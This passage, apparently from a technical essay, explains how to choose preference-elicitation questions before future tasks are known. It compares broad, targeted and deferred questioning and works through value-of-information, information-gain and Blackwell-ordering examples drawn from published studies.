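# Eliciting preferences when the future decision problems are not yet known

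## What is being decided when preferences are learned before the tasks are known?

Preference elicitation means asking people what they want so that another person or a machine can choose well for them. Clinical decision aids, shopping sites, household robots and assistants that run on large language models all do it. People will answer only so many questions, so designers have to choose them carefully. That is manageable when the decision is already known. It is much less clear what to ask when the decision comes later, because a question that seems irrelevant today may be the one that matters next month.

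*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system tested on 30 people. CLIPR asked each person up to five open-ended questions about their kitchen preferences, turned the answers into a short list of written rules, and used the rules to handle 55 ambiguous requests. For example, someone might ask for something to drink with a sandwich when iced green tea, water and coffee all satisfy the request but the person wants only one of them. CLIPR chose its questions by looking at 15 example requests. Of the 55 requests, 14 resembled these examples. The other 41 involved new objects, other social occasions or new dietary constraints, and some had nothing to do with kitchens. But the researchers built all of the requests around the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food,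 so the examples showed which subjects to ask about even when the later requests looked unfamiliar. In a real household, later requests may depend on preferences that the examples don't cover.

An assistant like this needs a plan for its five questions before it asks any of them. It could spread them across the person's tastes in general, focus them on the requests it expects, or save them until it gets a request it can't resolve.

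### Utilities, rewards and tasks

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much a person values it. When a system acts over many steps, like a robot crossing a room, researchers usually use the term *reward function* for a utility function that scores the states the system passes through, the actions it takes, or its whole trajectory. A *task* is one decision problem to solve for the person, made up of the available options, what they lead to, and any goal specific to the occasion. In a task with many steps, the *environment* is the part that determines which actions are possible and what they lead to. If the robot moves to a different house, the environment changes, but its owner presumably still dislikes muddy carpets.

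*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) formalises this separation. The person has a reward function θ that stays the same across tasks. Each task has its own environment and reward R, both known to the system, and the system should maximise θ + R. The paper's example is a self-driving car. R might reward the car for completing a parallel park, while θ covers the principles of good driving that hold on every trip, such as courtesy to other drivers. A car that maximised R alone could park neatly but box in the vehicles on either side. The system has to learn θ well enough for tasks it hasn't met.

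*Regret* is the utility that a choice loses compared with the best available choice, scored by the person's true utility function. In Amin and colleagues' model, for example, the loss on a task is the gap between the value of the best behaviour and that of the behaviour the system proposed. A system can be quite wrong about someone's preferences and still have zero regret, as long as its errors never change a choice.

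### What one answer does to a belief

A *query* is one question to the person, often a comparison of two options. The system's *belief* is its probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have. After each answer, the system updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate function by the chance that someone with that function would have given this answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

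For that it needs a model of how people answer, including how often they answer carelessly. The standard choice is the logistic model, also known as the Boltzmann model. The probability that a person with utility function $u$ prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[u(A) - u(B)]}}$$

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the model's choices are completely random, and as β goes to infinity, they become always optimal (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). For any β in between, the person's answer is dependable when the options differ widely in utility and close to random when they differ little.

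Suppose the kitchen assistant assigns probability 1/2 to each of two candidate utility functions and sets β to 4. It asks whether the person would rather have iced tea or coffee, and the person says iced tea.

| Candidate | Utility of iced tea | Utility of coffee | Belief before | Chance of answering "iced tea" | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cold drinks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
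| Likes coffee | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The updated belief in the cold-drinks function is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.31), or 0.74. A second identical answer would raise it to 0.89 if the errors in the two answers were independent. If β were 1, meaning the respondent was much less reliable, the first answer would have raised the belief only to 0.58.

The assistant now serves iced tea. If the person has the coffee-lover's utility function, the regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The assistant gives this a probability of 0.26, so its expected regret is about 0.05. The question could have changed the decision, because if the person had said coffee, the assistant's belief in the cold-drinks function would have dropped to 0.15 and coffee would have been the better drink to serve.

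But suppose the next request is for a snack, and both candidate functions give fruit 0.7 and crisps 0.2. The answer about drinks shifts the assistant's belief as much as before but doesn't change its decision, because it would have served fruit anyway. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in decisions from an answer its *value of information*. *Information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty, whether or not any decision depends on it. For the snack request, the drinks question has a lot of information gain but no value, and the assistant can't tell whether a question has value without some idea of what people will ask it to do.

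*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the logistic formula the multinomial logit model when there are several discrete options and the Bradley–Terry model when there are two. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend it well beyond explicit questions. For example, someone who switches a robot off has in effect preferred a trajectory where it stops to the one it was about to follow. They also justify the formula's shape by showing that it is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices are, on average, within some fixed margin of the best. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

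In one example, a robot has to get past a rug. The unknown reward function has three weights, for avoiding the rug, for not getting dirty and for reaching the goal. If answers are perfectly reliable, each comparison rules out every reward function that disagrees with it, and the remaining functions form the *feasible set*. If a person is shown one path across the rug and another around it, both ending at the goal, and chooses the path around, the answer eliminates the reward functions that favour walking on the rug. It reveals nothing about the weight on the goal, since both paths get there. If a later task forces a choice between reaching the goal and avoiding the rug, this answer won't determine which the person prefers.

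Only the product of β and the utility gap enters the formula for answers, so comparisons alone can't distinguish someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly from someone with mild preferences who answers carefully. Setting the scale requires other information. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, also object to using one constant β for every answer. Under that assumption, mistakes are random noise, but cognitive biases such as anchoring (leaning too heavily on the first thing one learned) push answers in a consistent direction. They propose having a language model estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a bias, and lowering β for the suspicious ones. Consistent errors matter when questions come early, because they don't average out with more questions and the system may carry them into every later task.

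### Three ways to spend the questions

**Broad elicitation** means asking questions to learn the whole utility or reward function. It is attractive because the system doesn't seem to need a forecast of its tasks, but it requires a description of outcomes that includes everything those tasks will depend on, and enough of the person's time to work through it. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a model of prenatal testing in which five attributes combine into 108 possible outcomes. More than 70 remain after removing those that are impossible, extremely unlikely or absent from medical practice. The classical way to measure the utility of one outcome is the standard gamble. The interviewer asks whether the person would prefer that outcome for certain or a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and repeats the question with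 different odds until the preference flips. Doing this for 70 outcomes would take a very long interview, and tired people give worse answers. The risk is therefore that the system runs out of questions, or the person becomes too tired to continue, when much of what the system has learned concerns outcomes that no task ever involves.

**Targeted elicitation** means asking only questions whose answers the system expects to change its decisions in the tasks it anticipates. This requires a *task distribution*, the probabilities of the tasks that may arise after the questions, or at least a stand-in for one. CLIPR uses a set of example requests as its stand-in. It considers asking about a preference only if the options in at least one example differ on it and no earlier answer has settled it. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of chores instead. Its household robot shares its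 owner's view through smart glasses. When the owner picks up a mug, the system looks up the tasks involving mugs that the robot can do, works out which personal facts could affect them, and asks about the ones it lacks, such as whose mug it is and what they drink from it. Targeted elicitation saves questions by leaving some preferences out, but those preferences may matter later. If no example request involves alcohol, CLIPR has no reason to ask whether the person drinks, and a system that guessed its tasks wrongly may have no warning that anything is missing.

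**Waiting** means asking once the task has arrived. The options are then known, so no forecast is needed. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a robot that asks a human expert for simple comparisons between two actions while it operates. It uses the expected value of a query to decide what to ask and when. Amin and colleagues study a version in which the system proposes its behaviour for each new task and the person gives a demonstration only if the regret exceeds some tolerance. Both approaches need a person who can respond in time, and the second also needs that person to recognise a bad proposal. Waiting risks delay, interruption, and decisions that come up when nobody is there to ask. The total burden may also grow with the number of tasks. Hyk and Saisubramanian designed CLIPR partly because giving feedback on every interaction burdens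 both the user and the system.

Many systems combine asking in advance with waiting. CLIPR begins with targeted questions but goes back to the user if its accuracy drops unexpectedly, which is a form of waiting. Asking in advance also relies on the person's preferences staying the same between the question and the task. Hyk and Saisubramanian state this assumption, and Amin and colleagues build it in by treating θ as constant.

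### Two starting points around 2000

Work on utility elicitation around 2000 mostly assumed the decision was already known. Chajewska and colleagues wanted to advise a pregnant woman on which prenatal test to have, if any, and on whether to end the pregnancy after the result. They treated her utility function as a random draw from a population distribution, which they estimated from the utility functions of 51 women. They chose each question by its value of information for that decision, and stopped asking when the expected regret of the current recommendation fell below a threshold.

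*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) likewise begins from a "decision scenario" with a fixed set of choices whose effects the system knows. The system can therefore ignore the utility of any outcome that can't occur in the scenario. If an outcome can occur but hardly affects the choice, asking about it may not be worth the effort. In a footnote, Boutilier calls the extension to several possible scenarios straightforward. That may be true mathematically, but someone still has to supply the scenarios and say how likely each one is.

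Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Part of its appeal was that the reward function could be reused when the environment changed. The alternative is to copy the behaviour directly, as a rule for which action to take in each state. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat Russell's argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, is likely to make the copied rule unusable, while the reward function still describes what the person wants. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, made the point more strongly, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

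This tradition tended to separate learning from use. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) criticises methods that infer the reward in one phase and automate decisions in another, because the questions are then chosen without regard to what the decisions require. Ng and Russell (2000) also identified at the outset, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, including one that assigns zero to everything. The choice among them may not matter in the environment where the system learned, but it can lead to different decisions in the next one.

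## How much is a question worth when the task is uncertain?

The easiest case is when the system already knows its task. Suppose the kitchen assistant has to serve either iced tea or coffee, and still gives probability 1/2 to each of its two candidate utility functions. Without asking, it would serve iced tea, which has an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for coffee. Only the answer "coffee", which has a probability of 0.40, would change that choice. Coffee would then have an expected utility of 0.56 and iced tea 0.46, so switching would gain 0.10. The question is therefore worth 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.04. If the person never answered wrongly, it would be worth 0.10.

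### One known decision

Let $U(b)$ be the expected utility of the best option under belief $b$, and let $b_y$ be the belief after answer $y$. The value of information of a question $q$ is

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,U(b_y) - U(b)$$

A question's value can't be negative if the system's belief and its model of how people answer are right, because the system could always ignore the answer. The value is zero exactly when the option that is best now stays best after every possible answer. Boutilier subtracts a penalty for the mental effort and time each question takes the person, and counts the question as worthwhile if the result is positive.

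The idea is older than the two papers from around 2000. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, Poh and Horvitz (1993) applied it to a host who must choose between an indoor and an outdoor party without knowing whether it will rain. The host is also unsure how much an indoor party is worth if it rains and if it doesn't. On current estimates, indoors is the better choice, with an expected utility of 0.61. The calculation shows how much the host would gain by determining those two utilities more precisely before deciding.

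Chajewska and colleagues tested the approach on prenatal testing. Each question was a single step of a standard gamble, at one set of odds. They simulated the interviews using the recorded utility functions of the 51 women, estimating the population distribution from four-fifths of them and testing on the rest. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the system asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With the tighter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and lost 0.001 to 0.015.

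That is very few questions on average for a model with 108 outcomes, but some cases went badly. The longest interview took 16 questions, and the worst recommendation under the looser threshold lost 0.28. The simulation also used a small sample and didn't include the mistakes a real patient might make. The questions were fairly easy, though. The odds in the first one were on average 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point, and people answer most reliably when they are far from indifference.

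Language-model agents can make the same calculation. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model itself estimates how likely each possible user intention is, predicts how the user would answer a closed question, and re-estimates the probabilities for each answer. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking, and acts once no question is worth that burden. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping.

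One experiment shows why counting bits isn't enough to measure a question's value. The agent had to identify either one of 100 animals, for a payoff of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a payoff of 10. If all the candidates are equally likely, identifying the animal takes about 6.6 bits of information and identifying the disease takes only 3.9. But a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much, which justifies asking more questions to reach it.

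### Why most of a utility function may not matter

A few questions can be enough because many different utility functions lead to the same choice. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*, measured this for the design of a tracked vehicle. A design has six dimensions, such as the length of the underbody, and the designer cares about four things: rear overhang, vehicle length, the area of track touching the ground, and how tightly the vehicle turns. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights for these four objectives and computed the best design for each set.

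For a vehicle with car-like (Ackermann) steering, the 1,000 sets of weights produced only five designs. One design was best for 50.5% of the sets, and the other four for 18.6%, 16.1%, 12.1% and 2.7%. There are so few because every objective in that model is a linear function of the dimensions, which puts the best design at a corner of the feasible range. The best design changes only when the weights change enough to make another corner better. A question that narrows the weights without ruling any corner in or out doesn't change the design.

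How much uncertainty about preferences matters also depends on where the plausible preferences lie. Liu and colleagues measured the spread of the best designs as an average squared distance. When they tripled the average weight on the turning objective but kept the weights' covariance the same, the spread fell from 0.27 to 0.009. The designer's preferences were about as uncertain as before, but almost all of the plausible ones now led to the same vehicle.

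The result was different for a vehicle that steers by driving its tracks at different speeds. Its turning objective is quadratic, so the best design changes smoothly with the weights, and tripling the average weight on turning only reduced the spread from 0.23 to 0.19. Almost any answer would change the design a little, but such a small change improves utility very little, because near a smooth optimum the utility lost grows with the square of the error. Spread is therefore only a rough guide to whether more questions are worthwhile. To put a value on a question, the system needs the utility lost by choosing the wrong design.

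Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, show that ignoring which options exist can waste questions. They simulated customers choosing a rental car from about 62 billion combinations of features. They had no probabilities over utility functions, so they measured worst-case regret, the most that a recommendation could lose under any utility function consistent with the answers so far. One strategy was to ask only about features of the car currently recommended and of the alternative that could beat it by the most. After 80 questions, this had cut worst-case regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2%. Another strategy, always halving the widest remaining range of uncertainty, did poorly because many of the questions were about combinations that no company rents out. In a similar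 test with houses, the halving strategy did reasonably well.

Questions about unavailable cars could still matter if the fleet changed, for instance to include luxury cars with four-cylinder engines, which this one lacked.

### Averaging over the tasks

Now suppose the system has to ask before it knows the task. Let $P(t)$ be the probability of task $t$, and let $U(b,t)$ be the expected utility of the best option in that task under belief $b$. The net value of a question is then

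$$\mathrm{Net}(q) = \sum_t P(t)\Big[\sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,U(b_y, t) - U(b, t)\Big] - c(q)$$

where $c(q)$ is the cost of asking. The system works out how much the question would improve each task, averages these improvements by how likely the tasks are, and subtracts the cost once.

The person answers the question first, then the task becomes known, and then the system acts. Because the system knows the task when it acts, it should choose the best option for each task rather than the single option that does best across all of them.

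Suppose a home system controls the living-room lights, and the next activity is equally likely to be reading or a film. Some people like bright light for reading and dim light for films, and others like the reverse. The system gives each type probability 1/2. The right light level is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The system sees the activity before it sets the lights, so asking which type the person is raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to 1, and the question is worth 0.5. If it had to set the lights before learning the activity, either setting would be right half the time whatever the person answered, and the question would be worth nothing. This second calculation applies to systems that have to commit early, such as a robot packing a suitcase for a trip whose plans aren't settled.

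De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, gives a general reason why the tasks' contributions add up. If a person faces two separate decisions and total utility is the sum of the utilities from each, then any piece of information is worth the sum of its values for the two decisions. Neither value can be negative, so adding a decision never makes information less valuable. De Lara also proves the converse, that if every possible source of information is worth at least as much in problem M as in problem L, then M is equivalent to L plus a separate decision.

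Adding an option to an existing decision, however, can make a question worthless. If the kitchen assistant could also serve lemonade, and both candidate utility functions gave lemonade 0.9, it would serve lemonade whatever the person said about tea and coffee. A designer who expects the system to gain new abilities therefore needs to consider whether those abilities will bring new tasks or just better options for the old ones.

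The formula assumes that a person's answer gives no information about which tasks will come. In practice, someone who says they love baking will probably ask for more recipes. When preferences and tasks are linked like this, the system has to update its beliefs about both together, and it also learns something about the person when a task arrives.

The second assumption is that utilities in different tasks share one scale. If a designer rates every task from 0 to 1, a perfect snack counts as much as a perfect mortgage, and the average will favour questions about snacks if snacks come up more often. Even with a shared utility function, information can add more expected utility in one decision but be worth more money in another. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two departments of a firm that have the same attitude to risk. The first can take a fair gamble on $1,000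 or stay out. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For some levels of risk aversion, learning the gamble's outcome in advance raises expected utility more in the first department, but the firm should be willing to pay more for the information in the second. The paper proves that the two measures are certain to agree across decisions only if utility is linear in money. A system that averages gains in utility should therefore measure the cost of asking in utility too, and shouldn't treat the average as the amount of money an answer is worth.

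### How stakes and frequency trade off

A small example shows how the probabilities and the stakes combine. A person has two unrelated tastes, A and B, each with two possible values that the system considers equally likely. The reward is 1 for matching taste A in a type-1 task, 4 for matching taste B in a type-2 task, and 0 otherwise. The next task is type 1 with probability $p$ and type 2 with probability $1-p$, and the system can ask one question before it.

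If the system doesn't ask anything, it guesses and is right half the time, so it expects 0.5 from a type-1 task and 2 from a type-2 task. Asking about A raises the type-1 value to 1 and leaves the type-2 value unchanged, so that question is worth $0.5p$. By the same reasoning, the question about B is worth $2(1-p)$.

| Probability of a type-1 task | Value of asking about A | Value of asking about B |
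|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The two questions are worth the same when $0.5p = 2(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.8$. The system should ask about A only if type-1 tasks are more than four times as common as type-2 tasks, because the other question is worth four times as much when its task occurs. Both answers carry exactly one bit, so information gain can't rank the questions. Weighting the bits by how often each task occurs would favor A whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5, but A is the wrong choice when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.8. If the system's estimate of $p$ falls on the wrong side of 0.8, it will ask the less valuable question.

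The threshold changes if one taste is harder to report. Suppose people always describe taste A correctly but get taste B right only 75% of the time. The answer about B then raises the chance of a match from 0.5 to 0.75, so it gains 1 instead of 2 in a type-2 task, and the threshold drops to $p = 2/3$.

If the system may ask more than one question, it can compare each question's expected gain with the penalty for asking it. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, both questions are worth asking at $p = 0.7$, but only the question about A is at $p = 0.9$. These figures assume a single future task. When a system expects many tasks, it adds up a question's gains across them and subtracts the penalty once, so questions with small gains per task can become worthwhile. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sums gains this way for web agents.

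### Questions that pay only together

In the A/B example, the value of asking both questions is the sum of their separate values, but in other problems it often isn't. If two preferences are correlated, the answer about one partly reveals the other, so asking about both is worth less than the sum. Asking both questions can also be worth more than the sum, which causes more trouble.

Suppose the assistant can order a plain pasta dish, which has a utility of 0.6 for this person, or a curry with coriander and chilli, which has a utility of 1 if the person likes both ingredients and 0 otherwise. The assistant assigns a probability of 1/2 to the person liking each ingredient, independently, so the curry has an expected utility of 0.25 and the assistant orders pasta. If it asks about coriander, the curry's expected utility rises to 0.5 after a yes and falls to 0 after a no. Both are below 0.6,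 so the assistant orders pasta either way and the question is worth nothing. The same is true of asking only about chilli. But if it asks both questions, there is a 1/4 chance of learning that the person likes both ingredients, in which case ordering the curry gains 0.4 over the pasta, so the pair of questions is worth 0.10.

If each question subtracts 0.03 from the gain, the best plan is to ask about coriander first and continue only if the answer is yes. That takes 1.5 questions on average and leaves a net gain of 0.055. A system that evaluates one question at a time asks nothing, because the first question appears to bring no gain to offset the 0.03.

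Boutilier built a larger example of the same problem. A person strongly likes two neighbouring outcomes out of six arranged in a circle, but the system doesn't know which two. It can choose one of six gambles, each split evenly between two neighbours, or a safe option worth about 0.75. A single answer narrows the possibilities to two pairs at best, and the best gamble is then worth about 0.73, so the one-question planner takes the safe option without asking anything. With enough answers to identify the pair, the system could get about 0.95. Boutilier therefore treated the whole interview as a sequential decision problem, in which the value of a question includes the value of the questions that can follow it. But solving this problem required rough approximations, and the system sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

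In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) traces this pattern to the economists Radner and Stiglitz, who pointed out in 1984 that the value of information may not have diminishing returns, so the first bit of information can be worth less than the next.

Most systems look only one question ahead. Chajewska and colleagues did so because considering every future combination of questions was intractable. With 50 possible yes/no questions, looking three questions ahead means checking nearly a million sequences of questions and answers. Dong and colleagues also look one question ahead. Wang and colleagues choose questions greedily and recompute the values after each answer, but they state that they have no guarantee of how close this comes to the best set of questions.

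Uncertainty about the task can make the problem better or worse. Suppose the next request might instead be for a salad, where matching the person's taste for coriander alone is worth 1. If the salad has a probability of 0.2, the coriander question is worth 0.10 even without the chilli question. A one-step planner asks it and, after a yes, calculates that the chilli question is worth asking too. If the salad has a probability of only 0.05, the planner values the coriander question at 0.025, slightly less than the penalty for asking it. The planner therefore asks nothing, even though asking about coriander and following up after a yes would have gained a net 0.075.

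## Does learning the whole utility function avoid guessing the tasks?

Every calculation in the previous section needed a task distribution, and a wrong one could make the system ask the less valuable question or none at all. Learning the whole utility function seems to avoid this problem.

To choose questions without reference to any task, the system needs a measure of how much an answer teaches it about the utility function as a whole. Let $w$ stand for the unknown parameters of the utility function, such as the robot's weights on avoiding the rug and reaching the goal. The information gain of a question $q$ with possible answers $y$ is

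$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(w) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,H(w \mid y, q)$$

The entropy $H(w) = -\sum_w P(w)\log P(w)$ is highest when all candidates are equally likely and zero when only one remains. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats. The expected reduction in entropy from learning an answer is the *mutual information* between the answer and the parameters.

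Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced this measure for statistical experiments, building on Shannon's work. Lindley had in mind experiments meant "to gain knowledge about the world" and not to reach decisions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used it to choose a robot's questions about its reward function. They rewrote it as a difference between two uncertainties:

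$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_w\,H(y \mid w, q)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. For the kitchen assistant's question about iced tea and coffee, the first is 0.97 bits and the second is 0.71, so the information gain is 0.26 bits. If the person would answer at random, the two terms are equal and the question has no information gain, however unsure the robot is about the answer. An earlier criterion, volume removal, didn't make this trade-off and could favour questions that people find hard to answer.

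A system can choose questions by information gain without listing the possible tasks or solving any of them. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that one regret-based alternative has to find the best trajectory for any reward function it considers, which may be impractical for a robot. The system can also reuse the answers in any later task that depends on the same parameters.

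Maximising information gain even solves the curry problem, where asking about coriander or chilli alone was worth nothing but asking about both was worth 0.10. Each question gains 1 bit of information, so a system that maximises information gain asks both. But it would ask both even if nobody ever wanted curry, and it has no way to compare a bit with the effort of answering.

### A ceiling that holds for every task

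The best argument for counting bits is that they limit what a question can be worth in every task at once. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, then for any task $t$,

$$\mathrm{VOI}_t(q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{IG}(q)}$$

with information gain in nats. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves this for algorithms that choose which computation to run next, and the same proof works for questions to a person.

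Let $p$ be the system's belief before the answer and $p_y$ its belief afterwards. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}(p_y, p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w |p_y(w) - p(w)|$, is the largest change in the probability of any event. With utilities between 0 and 1, the update changes each option's expected utility by at most this distance. The expected utility of the best option therefore can't rise by more than that either. Averaging over the possible answers gives

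$$\mathrm{VOI}_t(q) \le \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{TV}(p_y, p)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_y \,\|\, p)}\Big] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_y \,\|\, p)\big]} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{IG}(q)}$$

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The third uses Jensen's inequality, since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. The last step holds because the average divergence of the updated belief from the original one equals the information gain.

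In the example with tastes A and B, a reliable answer about A carries 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, so the ceiling on its value is 0.59. The answer is worth 0.5 in a type-1 task. Rewards in type-2 tasks go up to 4, which raises the ceiling for the question about B to 2.35, and that question is worth 2. The iced-tea question was worth only 0.04, far below its ceiling of 0.30.

The ceiling applies to each task separately, so it also applies to their average under any task distribution. This gives broad elicitation a guarantee when the utility function is one of a finite list of candidates. Further questions can't yield more information than the entropy that remains, so once that entropy is down to $H$ nats, the system's expected regret is at most $\sqrt{H/2}$ in any task, including tasks nobody anticipated.

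To limit the expected regret to 0.05 using this guarantee, the system has to reduce the entropy to 0.005 nats. With only two candidates, that means being about 99.94% sure of one of them. Being 95% sure would have been enough, because the system could act on the more likely candidate and lose at most 1 in the other 5% of cases. If the weights are continuous, there is no guarantee, because determining them exactly would take infinitely many bits.

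A low information gain doesn't prove that a question is trivial, either. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely tastes, and reports it correctly only 55% of the time. A choice that matches the taste is worth 1, and one that doesn't is worth 0. The answer carries 0.007 bits, but following it raises the expected value of the choice by 0.05. The upper bound is also 0.05, so it can't be made much tighter for weak evidence like this.

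### A large gain can be worth nothing

There is no matching lower bound. Tuisov shows that choosing the most informative question can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value. To adapt the construction to preferences, suppose a system is planning dinner for a guest. The guest is equally likely to prefer white or blue napkins and has a 10% chance of being vegetarian. Serving the wrong food is 500 times as bad as choosing the wrong napkins.

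The napkin question has an information gain of 1 bit, and the meat question has only 0.47 bits. But if utilities run from 0 to 1, the napkin question is worth about 0.001 and the meat question about 0.10. Making the napkins less important makes this ratio more extreme without changing either question's information gain. Counting only information about which choice is best doesn't help, because the best choice here includes the right napkins.

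An answer can also concern something that no task involves. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) constructs an extreme case with an unknown function of one variable, assumed to have similar values at nearby points and almost unrelated values at distant ones. Only the values between 0 and 1 matter, but the learner takes noisy measurements at the points $M, 2M, \ldots, M^2$. Each measurement adds about half a bit of information about the function because it is nearly independent of the others. As $M$ grows, the total information about the function grows without limit, while the information about its values between 0 and 1 falls to zero. For example, the variable could be the sweetness of a drink, and the system could be asking only about drinks far sweeter than any it can serve.

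That function has infinitely many parameters. In a linear model, by contrast, learning the parameters usually improves predictions for all inputs, as Bickford Smith and colleagues note. Broad elicitation is therefore safer when a utility function has a few weights and most tasks depend on all of them.

Even then, counting bits can overstate progress. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) compared information about parameters with information about future observations, and found that the gap between them grows rapidly with the sample size. Suppose a system estimates one number from noisy measurements, and the noise and the system's initial uncertainty about the number each have a variance of 1. After 100 measurements, the system has gained 3.3 bits of information about the number but only 0.49 bits about the next measurement. The first figure keeps growing with more data, but the second cannot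 exceed 0.5.

### When one question is better for every task

Some questions are better than others whatever the task. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) worked out when this happens, calling one experiment more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions and losses, any expected losses a person can achieve with the second are also achievable with the first. The first is certain to be more informative if the second's result is a degraded copy of the first's, made by randomly replacing the original result using fixed probabilities that don't depend on the truth.

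In 1951 Blackwell could prove the converse only for two states of the world. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with extending the equivalence to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and then removes the restriction to finitely many outcomes. The result, now known as Blackwell's theorem, is that one question is at least as good as another in every task exactly when the second question's answer is a degraded copy of the first's.

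In the iced-tea question, for example, the two candidate utility functions lead to the answer "iced tea" with probabilities 0.88 and 0.31 when β is 4, and 0.62 and 0.45 when β is 1. The assistant could reproduce the less reliable answers from the more reliable ones by randomly recording "iced tea" for 66% of the "iced tea" answers and 36% of the "coffee" answers. The more careful respondent's answers are therefore at least as useful for every task that depends on which candidate is right.

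Blackwell also proved that if one question is better than another in this sense, it remains better when each is combined with the same third question, as long as the answers are independent given the person's utility function. A system can therefore discard the worse question without planning the rest of the interview.

Most pairs of questions don't have this relationship. If tastes A and B are independent, random replacement can't turn an answer about A into an answer about B. Two questions about the same taste may not be ranked either. Suppose the kitchen assistant is deciding whether to serve a curry that is worth 1 to someone who loves chilli and 0 to someone who hates it. It considers the two equally likely. It can ask whether the person would eat the hottest curry on a menu. Chilli haters always say no, and lovers say yes half the time. Or it can ask about a very mild curry. Lovers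 always say yes, and haters say no half the time.

| Question | Information gain | Value if the alternative is pasta, worth 0.8 | Value if the alternative is plain rice, worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you eat the hottest curry? | 0.31 bits | 0.05 | 0 |
| Would you eat a very mild curry? | 0.31 bits | 0 | 0.05 |

If the alternative to the curry is pasta, the assistant serves the pasta unless it is more than 80% sure that the person loves chilli, and only a yes to the hottest curry can make it that sure. If the alternative is rice, the assistant serves the curry unless it is more than 80% sure that the person hates chilli, and only a no to the mild curry can make it that sure. The assistant therefore has no reason to prefer one question to the other until someone specifies how likely pasta and rice are.

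Blackwell also studied a weaker comparison that considers only tasks with a limited number of options. He found that when there are only two possible states, as in the chilli example, this comparison ranks no more questions than one that considers all tasks.

*On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) notes that statisticians disagree about what counts as a valid measure of information, and proposes that any measure should at least respect Blackwell's ordering. Information gain does, because degrading an answer never increases it. But a higher information gain doesn't mean that a question is better for every task, or even for the task at hand. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a decision with two options and a noisy signal that has two separate error rates. Changing those rates can raise the decision maker's expected utility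 while lowering the mutual information.

### The tasks hidden in the bits

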